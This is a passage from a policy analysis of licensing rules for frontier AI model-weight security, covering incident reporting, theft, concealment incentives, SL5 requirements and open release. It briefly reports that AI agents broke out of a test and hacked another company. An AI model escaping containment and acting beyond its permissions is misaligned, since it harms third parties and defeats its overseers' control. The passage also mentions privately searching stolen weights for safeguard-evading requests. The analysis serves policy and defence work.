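Current AI rules are narrower, and the American ones were not written to address silent theft. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text of California's law, SB 53. IRMI, an insurance publisher, summarises New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's provisions are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the chapter that also contains the Security Goal.

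| Rule | When theft counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Access to weights or their theft "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes it happened; 24 hours for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California |
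| EU Code | An unauthorised person gains access to weights or transfers them | Five days after the developer becomes aware | The European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| US nuclear rules | Theft, loss or attempted theft of nuclear material | One hour after discovery | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) draws attention to the gap between New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day one, but the injury requirement matters much more. If a foreign service copied the invented applicant's weights in October 2027 and used them quietly, neither state's provision on weights would require a report. Injuries might follow years later in another country, and perhaps nobody would connect them with the theft.

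New York's original bill, published by the New York State Senate, had better wording. It covered theft of weights, inadvertent release and "unauthorized use of a frontier model", provided the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment, also published by the Senate, replaced this with California's wording. People could still argue about whether an event showed increased risk, but a developer could at least meet that requirement before anyone had been hurt.

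California's reporting threshold has already excluded a serious incident of another kind. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state said the event did not meet the threshold. The governor's November recommendations include wider reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out the Californian law, also calls for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

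The EU Code is the best of the three AI rules for this purpose. It covers access as well as transfer, and it applies when the developer suspects its model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood". The developer must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. However, the Code gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by harm to people, property, infrastructure, the environment or fundamental rights. A developer could therefore argue that a theft that has caused no visible harm is not a serious incident. The argument seems weak, since the Code expressly lists theft of weights, but an international licence should rule it out.

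Nuclear operators have a much shorter deadline, with only 15 minutes to report an armed attack. They can also call somebody who can send help. An international convention on nuclear material requires a state that suffers a theft to inform, as soon as possible, other states that appear to be concerned. California may pass AI incident reports to the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 does not provide for warning anyone abroad.

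### Anthropic's April 2026 incident

An incident at Anthropic shows why access without copying needs its own definition. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. An unauthorised group used it anyway. The Next Web reports that the group got in through an outside vendor's systems, apparently with help from an employee of an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had reached its core systems, and none of the accounts describes a theft of weights.

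Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training start-up Mercor. The group reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic later said it had revoked the access and had no other such concerns, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC.

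SB 53 would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the group apparently never touched the weights. Nor would the RAISE Act as amended, had it been in force. The phrase "unauthorized use" in New York's original text fits the facts exactly, so a report under that version would have depended on whether a few curious users increased the risk of critical harm. The EU Code is harder to apply. Using a model through a vendor's account is not access to its weights, but it might fall under the Code's wider category of a "serious cybersecurity breach".

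Under the four definitions above, Anthropic would have had 72 hours to report. The danger was mainly misuse. One conversation running nonstop for two weeks at 50 tokens a second produces about 60 million tokens, far fewer than the billions that distillers have reportedly collected. But a hostile group could have spent those two weeks looking for flaws in other people's software. A prompt report would have let other vendors check their own accounts.

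The incident also exposes a gap in the fourth definition. Someone found Mythos by using knowledge of how the company names and places its models, which is not an algorithmic secret. The applicant should therefore also report the loss of any details of its defences that an attacker could exploit, including losses at its suppliers.

### What a licence can still do after the weights have gone

A 2023 leak suggests how little a developer can recover. In February, Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the copies kept spreading, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops. In July, Meta released the next version for almost anyone to download.

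In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that performed suspiciously like one made by Mistral, a French company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mensch did not demand that the user remove it, and joked that the user might consider giving credit.

Neither model was dangerous enough for its loss to be a disaster. In both cases the leaker also published the file, so the developer soon found out, whereas a state would keep its copy private. Even then, a licence could help in four ways.

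A warning is probably the most valuable response to a theft. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the makers of important software can use the developer's copy to look for the same flaws and fix them first. Governments can prepare for attacks that would otherwise surprise them. The reviewer can issue the warning without disclosing how the thief got in.

Suspending further training keeps the thief from returning for a better checkpoint. If the invented applicant lost its weights in mid-October, the thief would have a model with about a third of its planned training and a reason to come back for the finished one. The suspension should end when investigators have found and closed the route the thief used. If they cannot find it, the applicant may have to move to another data hall.

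Tracing works best when each authorised copy carries a different hidden mark. If a copy turns up in public, its mark points to the recipient who lost it, as Mistral's watermark might have done. The reviewer could also ask cloud companies to search for the stolen file, though a thief can alter the file or buy the few dozen chips needed to run it privately.

Finally, the reviewer has to reassess every other model exposed to the same flaw. If the thief exploited the host's firmware, every developer with a data hall run by that host may have lost its weights too. The victim's public products also need new tests, because someone who holds the weights can search privately, for as long as they like, for requests that get past the safeguards, and then try them on the version the company sells.

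### Revocation, fault and protection for reporters

Ending the licence automatically after any theft would be a simple rule and would give the applicant a strong reason to prevent theft. But even SL4 will not stop every state operation, so the invented applicant could keep every promise and still lose its weights, and then its licence. The rule would also discourage the company from reporting a theft, because the report would end its licence.

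Penalties based on fault avoid this. Investigators would check whether the applicant had followed its plan and fine it if it had not, for example if it had let the 12 unvetted technicians go in and out of the hall. SB 53 works partly this way, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published safety framework. But investigators may need months to establish fault, and they depend on records kept by the companies under suspicion.

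A third approach protects firms that report promptly. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the European Commission's position that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm doubts this will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable, because a regulator will find it hard to disregard a broken control it has read about.

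The three approaches can work together if the reviewer separates safety measures from punishment. Suspension would follow every confirmed theft, whoever was to blame. Fines would depend on fault, with a large reduction for a firm that reported on time. The reduction should not apply to weaknesses that managers knew about and did not fix, because they could then neglect security and still reduce the fine by reporting the theft promptly.

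### The incentive to conceal

Suppose reporting a theft would cost the firm $500 million in suspended training, lost customers and investigations, and that outsiders discover one concealed theft in five. Let R be the cost of reporting, q the chance that a concealed theft is discovered, and P the firm's total loss if it is. Concealment costs qP on average, so reporting is cheaper only when P is greater than R/q. With these invented figures, the total loss must exceed $2.5 billion. If that loss includes the $500 million the firm had tried to avoid, the fine itself must exceed $2 billion.

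SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the expected fine is $200,000, compared with the $500 million. The RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, which hardly changes the comparison. These fines would not persuade a firm to report if it considered only money, though it may report for other reasons, including decency and fear of how customers would react.

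Few legislators would set a fine of $2.5 billion, and some developers could not pay it. The reviewer can lower the necessary figure by making reports cheaper or concealment easier to discover:

| Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1 in 5 | $2.5 billion |
| $500 million | 1 in 2 | $1 billion |
| $100 million | 1 in 5 | $500 million |
| $100 million | 1 in 2 | $200 million |

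Protecting prompt reporters lowers the first number. So does confidentiality, which both American laws provide by exempting incident reports from public records requests. Employees can raise the second number. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report dangers or violations, but only if their job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not protect a technician at the host, and it offers no reward to the staff it does cover. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. On a $500 million penalty, that would be at least $50 million, enough that any conspiracy of a dozen people could easily break down.

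Personal criminal liability also helps, because executives cannot pass a conviction on to shareholders. In 2016 hackers copied data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and did not disclose the breach for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with American states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the government's investigation.

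The calculation applies only to firms that know about a theft. A very large penalty for concealment gives managers a reason not to look for one, especially as skilled intrusions often go undetected anyway. The licence therefore has to require regular searches by outsiders and set a minimum period for keeping records. New York's deadline helps because it can start from facts that support a "reasonable belief", so a firm cannot postpone its report by never reaching a conclusion.

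### When the host was at fault

Suppose the thief used the doubtful firmware, which the host had promised to replace but did not. The duty table assigns that work, but the host and the applicant may still blame each other. The RAISE Act lets a developer argue that another party was responsible for the harm. That is fair to the developer, but it could mean that nobody pays if the host has no licence.

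Nuclear liability treaties hold the operator of a plant exclusively liable to victims, even when a supplier's mistake caused the accident, so victims do not have to work out who was at fault. An AI licence could similarly make the applicant liable for the whole loss, and the applicant could then recover the host's share under their contract.

That recovery is doubtful because cloud contracts often cap the host's liability at about a year's fees. For the invented hall, a year's rent at $2 per chip per hour is roughly $560 million. If the theft caused $2 billion in losses, the applicant could recover little more than a quarter, and the host would have less reason to take care. A joint licence is better because the reviewer can fine the host directly for failures in the work it promised to do. The host should also face its own penalty for concealment. Otherwise it could discover the altered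 firmware and replace it without telling the applicant, who would then have nothing to report.

### When the thief is a member state

The hardest case is a theft by one of the governments that run the reviewing body. A report to the reviewer would tell the thief that its operation had been discovered, and perhaps which evidence exposed it. Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, this would happen automatically, because the United States and China receive everything the technical body holds. The first report could instead go to a few officials who are allowed to delay sharing it while investigators work. They would have to delay sharing it with every member, since they would rarely know at the start which one to exclude.

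Punishing a theft is no easier, because a member with a veto could block any finding against itself, and investigators can seldom prove who was behind a skilled intrusion without revealing intelligence sources. International law has no general ban on espionage, so the treaty would have to forbid the theft of weights explicitly. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. American officials later accused China of breaking the promise, China denied it, and no neutral body was responsible for settling the dispute.

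A treaty could allow measures against a member state suspected of theft that require less proof than a fine. Other members could remove the state's inspectors from their sites, stop sharing security files with it and delay chip exports to it while an independent panel examined the evidence. An applicant that had met its licence conditions should not be fined for a theft by a member state, because a government could then steal a foreign company's model and cause the company to be fined.

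If the applicant's own government orders it to hand over a copy of the model weights, the law may also forbid the company to tell anyone. The licence could require the company to state each month that it has received no such order, so a missing statement would be a warning. But a determined government could force the company to keep sending the statements. The reviewer would then depend on an employee who disobeyed, or on another state's spies, to learn of the order.

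## Whether the highest level would leave only state-backed projects

Developers have reason to fear that their own governments will take their weights, but a developer aiming for SL5 may be unable to manage without its government's help. That leads to an argument that a reviewer should consider before requiring SL5 of anyone:

1. A project at SL5 needs vetted staff, secure buildings, trusted hardware and intelligence about its attackers.
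2. Only governments can supply some of these.
3. A rule that demands SL5 therefore admits only projects that a capable state supports.

The reviewer has asked the hypothetical applicant only for SL4, but its next model might need SL5. The argument starts from a reasonable premise, because an applicant that neglected any of the four would leave an OC5 attacker an easy way in. It is less clear how much of this only a government can supply, and "supports" could mean anything from a government briefing to government ownership.

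### What only a government can supply

Secure buildings are the easiest of the four for a private company to buy. American defence contractors have long built rooms for classified work, and the technical specifications are public. Data centre builders would have to learn these specifications because ordinary standards rarely cover stray electromagnetic signals, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026).

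Private companies also make the chips, though governments hold some of the technology for protecting them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) proposed a two-to-three-year national effort to make SL5 possible. As part of it, the US government would help chip makers use anti-tamper technology, some of which it has so far declined to share.

Encryption devices are a harder case. Thiergart and colleagues accept devices that have passed an ordinary federal test, but have not settled whether SL5 needs the "Type 1" equipment that the NSA certifies for classified information. A company can't buy Type 1 equipment without government approval, so requiring it could give the state a veto over which companies reach SL5.

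Companies can gather some intelligence from the attacks on their own systems. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much of the technical data that firms can already get and too little that would help executives decide how much to invest. But only an intelligence service is likely to know that a foreign agency has made a particular developer a priority. The service can tell employees with security clearances, or send the company a "tearline", a declassified summary that leaves out the source.

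The argument is strongest on vetting, because private companies have no access to intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call their own vetting scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and ask whether it is enough. They rely on two-person approval partly to compensate. Suppose a state has placed two agents among 100 people who can approve copies of the weights. If software picks two approvers at random, it has a one in 4,950 chance of picking both agents, and every failed attempt risks exposing them. Such controls reduce the damage from poor vetting but do not stop the agents from looking for a way to copy the weights without approval.

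Belfield thinks companies "may need" their state's help at the highest levels. The argument that only state-backed projects would remain depends on a stronger claim, but the evidence supports roughly Belfield's. An SL5 project probably needs a government for vetting and some intelligence, but can get most of its buildings and hardware elsewhere.

Government help would not guarantee SL5 either. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that drew on 21 security experts, notes that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. In 2015 the US government announced that intruders had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, including the forms that the SL5 draft uses as a model for its own disclosure forms.

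Government help may not be available when a company asks for it. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to data centres or leading the response to an attack on one. Mitch and colleagues add that CISA lost red-team staff in early 2025.

### Timing and cost

For now, probably nobody could meet an SL5 condition on training, even with government backing. The SL5 Task Force aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues want it mainly for companies close to automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. Even if the task force meets its target, SL5 could arrive after the models that most need protecting.

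Running a finished model securely is easier than training one securely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites that could be built today with proven technology if users accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Training teams could not work under those limits because they change their software constantly. An SL5 rule that took effect now would therefore be a moratorium on frontier training by governments as well as companies.

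Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars, but does not break the figure down. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and run, which comes to $8.5 billion a year, or $42.5 billion over five years, without special security. If Nevo's figure includes chips and electricity, security might be a small part of it. If the figure covers security alone, SL5 could double the cost of a site. IAPS reports that data centre operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the largest companies could probably pay in either case.

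Starting late could cost more than the security itself. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose over $5 billion. If SL5 added 10% to that site's annual cost, or $850 million, a year's delay to rebuild an unsuitable hall would cost about as much as six years of the extra security.

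Smaller developers would have more trouble with costs that do not shrink with the site, such as a vetting office and an elite red team. If these came to a hypothetical $300 million a year, they would add 3.5% to the annual cost of the one-gigawatt site, but more than half to the roughly $560 million a year that the hypothetical applicant pays for its hall.

### Advice, contracts and ownership

A state can back a project in several ways, and each gives it a different kind of power:

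| Form of backing | What the state does | Existing example | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and vetting | Checks staff, shares intelligence and tests defences | Security checks on American port workers | Influence over who works on the project |
| Contract | Pays for work and sets security rules for it | Defence contractors | The power to withdraw work and clearances |
| Ownership | Builds and owns the site, perhaps with a private operator | US national laboratories | Control of the building, and easy access to the weights |

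SL5 seems to need only advice and vetting from the government. Mitch and colleagues describe several ways a government could vet staff without taking over the company. In the simplest, a developer submits names and an agency answers "pass" or "fail". American chemical plants once had to screen staff against a terrorism watchlist in a similar way, and the programme found at least ten people with suspected terrorist links. A terrorism list would rarely identify a spy, so an AI scheme would have to search counter-intelligence files too.

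The government could also investigate people in sensitive jobs without giving them a clearance. This might cover foreign citizens, but the agency that handles clearances would need new legal powers. Alternatively, the government could give full clearances to researchers whose work it considered important to the nation, even if their employer had no federal contract, but only American citizens would be eligible, and the agency already has a substantial backlog.

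Nevo goes further and proposes government-owned SL5 sites that private partners would help to run, much like the national laboratories. Small prototypes that run models but don't train them would come first. But *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), for which Gladstone AI interviewed over 100 specialists, warns that a national project would be difficult to set up and secure.

### What defence contractors' clearances show

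American defence contractors show that a private firm can work under state-grade security rules. More than 10,000 company sites hold a facility clearance, which lets them handle classified information. The federal rule for contractors, published in the eCFR, covers classified information that contractors develop as well as information the government gives them.

To qualify, a company must be organised under American law and have cleared American citizens in its key management posts. A government agency or a cleared contractor must also sponsor it for work that requires classified information. RAND describes a similar rule for individuals. A developer that wanted only to protect its own weights would not qualify, so a legislator who required SL5 would have to create another way for it to do so.

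A company with foreign investors can still qualify. It must disclose foreign shareholdings of 5% or more, and the government then decides which limits it needs. A foreign investor with a small stake might only have to stay away from classified work. If foreigners control the company, cleared American directors may have to oversee its security. Under the strictest arrangements, cleared Americans vote the foreign owner's shares, and the owner keeps a say only in a few major decisions, such as selling the business. The American subsidiary of BAE Systems, a British arms company, has worked for the Pentagon for years under a special security agreement.

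These limits would matter to frontier developers, several of which rely on private capital. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* highlights investors from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Under rules like the contractors', these investors could probably keep their shares if they gave up access to technical information and any power to choose the security staff.

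A facility clearance still doesn't prove that a company meets SL5. In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter, partly through contractors' networks. They apparently missed the most sensitive material, which was kept on computers with no outside connection. Clearances show that companies can accept the rules and still make a profit, but they are weaker evidence that the rules would stop an OC5 operation.

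### Who would control the projects

A government that vets a project's staff can stop the project without owning any of it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the suspension of clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, a security company that employed Chris Krebs. Krebs had led CISA in 2020 and rejected Trump's claims of election fraud. SentinelOne could carry on because it needed few clearances, but a developer at SL5 whose staff lost theirs might have to halt its training run within days.

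The law could limit this power by giving every qualified applicant the right to be vetted by a fixed date, to receive written reasons for a refusal, and to appeal. Clearances are a poor basis for these rights, because the US Supreme Court held in 1988 that a review board could not second-guess the reasons for denying one. The separate checks that Mitch and colleagues describe would be a better basis, since Congress would have to write new rules for them anyway.

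Requiring SL5 could also entrench a few companies. Belfield already expects frontier regulation to concern only five to ten of the largest, and this requirement would narrow that field further. A company that had already met SL5 would have good reason to lobby against anything that made it cheaper for its rivals to do so.

The host state could take the weights too, perhaps with help from staff it had vetted. To address this, Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models at highly secure sites. Belfield argues that this could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or country. The partnership might reassure allies, but it would give China little reassurance.

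Partners could make secret copying harder by dividing the keys to the stored weights. If each of five governments held one part and any export required three parts, the host could not quietly order a copy from storage. It could still send soldiers into the building to try to take the weights from running machines, but the other four would probably find out.

Urenco, which enriches uranium, is a precedent for sharing a dangerous technology this way. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop the technology together under joint government supervision, and the arrangement has lasted. But that supervision didn't prevent one of the worst thefts in nuclear history, which poor control of a subcontractor's employee made possible. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for the Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s and used them in its weapons programme.

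### Slower research and published weights

SL5's restrictions on software, buildings and staff would slow research even if every applicant could get government help. Nevo replies that developing the tools for SL5 does not slow anyone down until somebody decides to use them. That is true while the tools are being researched and prototyped, but a licence condition would require applicants to use them.

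Two changes would reduce the burden. The reviewer could require SL5 only for models close to automating AI research and accept SL4 or less for weaker ones. It could also phase in the requirement, for example by demanding a suitable building and chips from 2028 and the full level from 2030. Phasing gives companies time to build, but if models can automate AI research in 2028, the reviewer would have to refuse runs that would produce them or accept SL4 for the models most worth stealing. Refusal seems better, because how dangerous a model is doesn't depend on when the full requirement takes effect.

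Governments could also offer companies help with energy and permits in return for accepting security requirements, as IFP's *Special Compute Zones* proposes for American companies. Delays are so expensive that the savings from getting a permit a year early could pay for much of the extra protection.

None of this helps a developer that publishes its weights, because anybody can then download them and the developer could not meet even SL1. A lasting duty to protect weights therefore rules out open release at every security level.

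*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. In tests on 41 flaws in a browser engine, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models achieved about 20 times.

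A reviewer could reasonably let a developer publish a model that had failed both tests. K3 is a harder case, because one success in ten is enough for a criminal who can run it a hundred times. The licence could let developers publish once tests showed little danger, or once people could already download an equally capable model. Open developers would then lose the right to publish at the frontier but keep it for weaker models. They would also have to pay for security during training without knowing whether they could publish.

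### What applicants would face in different countries

American applicants would have the best chance of reaching SL5. The SL5 Task Force says its mission is to give "U.S. AI Labs" the option of reaching it, and American agencies have the intelligence and vetting experience to help. The main obstacles would be the lack of a lead agency, the clearance backlog and the companies' dependence on foreign researchers. An American company could probably stay private, though it would need the government's continued goodwill.

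A Chinese applicant could get state help more easily but would find it harder to limit. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so a foreign reviewer would doubt that a company could keep its weights from the government. A Chinese developer that trains on American-designed chips also depends on suppliers from the country whose spies it most needs to keep out. Western developers have a milder version of this problem because their data centres rely on some Chinese components, according to IAPS. The rule would also force Moonshot and other Chinese companies that publish their best models to change their business.

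European countries have capable security services and clearance systems, but each EU member state remains responsible for its own national security. A French applicant could ask French agencies to vet its staff, while a project spread over several countries would need their security services to trust one another's checks. Such a project would also need chips from abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They recommend pooling capability within regions. For Europe, a shared SL5 site, supervised much as Urenco is, seems more realistic than one in each country.

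Most smaller states could not train frontier models even without a security condition. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a state that could just afford a frontier run today would need 8 to 43 times as much money in three years. They think smaller states can realistically control how they run and use models, but not train their own at the leaders' pace.

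For these states, requiring SL5 would do more harm by restricting access to other countries' models. Open-weight models are their main protection against being cut off, and the requirement would leave them only older or weaker ones. The danger became clear in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

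Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access. A treaty could offer these guarantees to states that accept the security condition, including, say, 90 days' notice before any member lost a model it relied on. The promise would have to bind governments as well as developers, because a government caused the June shutdown. Smaller states would also want votes in the reviewing body, so that a country breaking the promise could not count on approval for its companies' next training runs.
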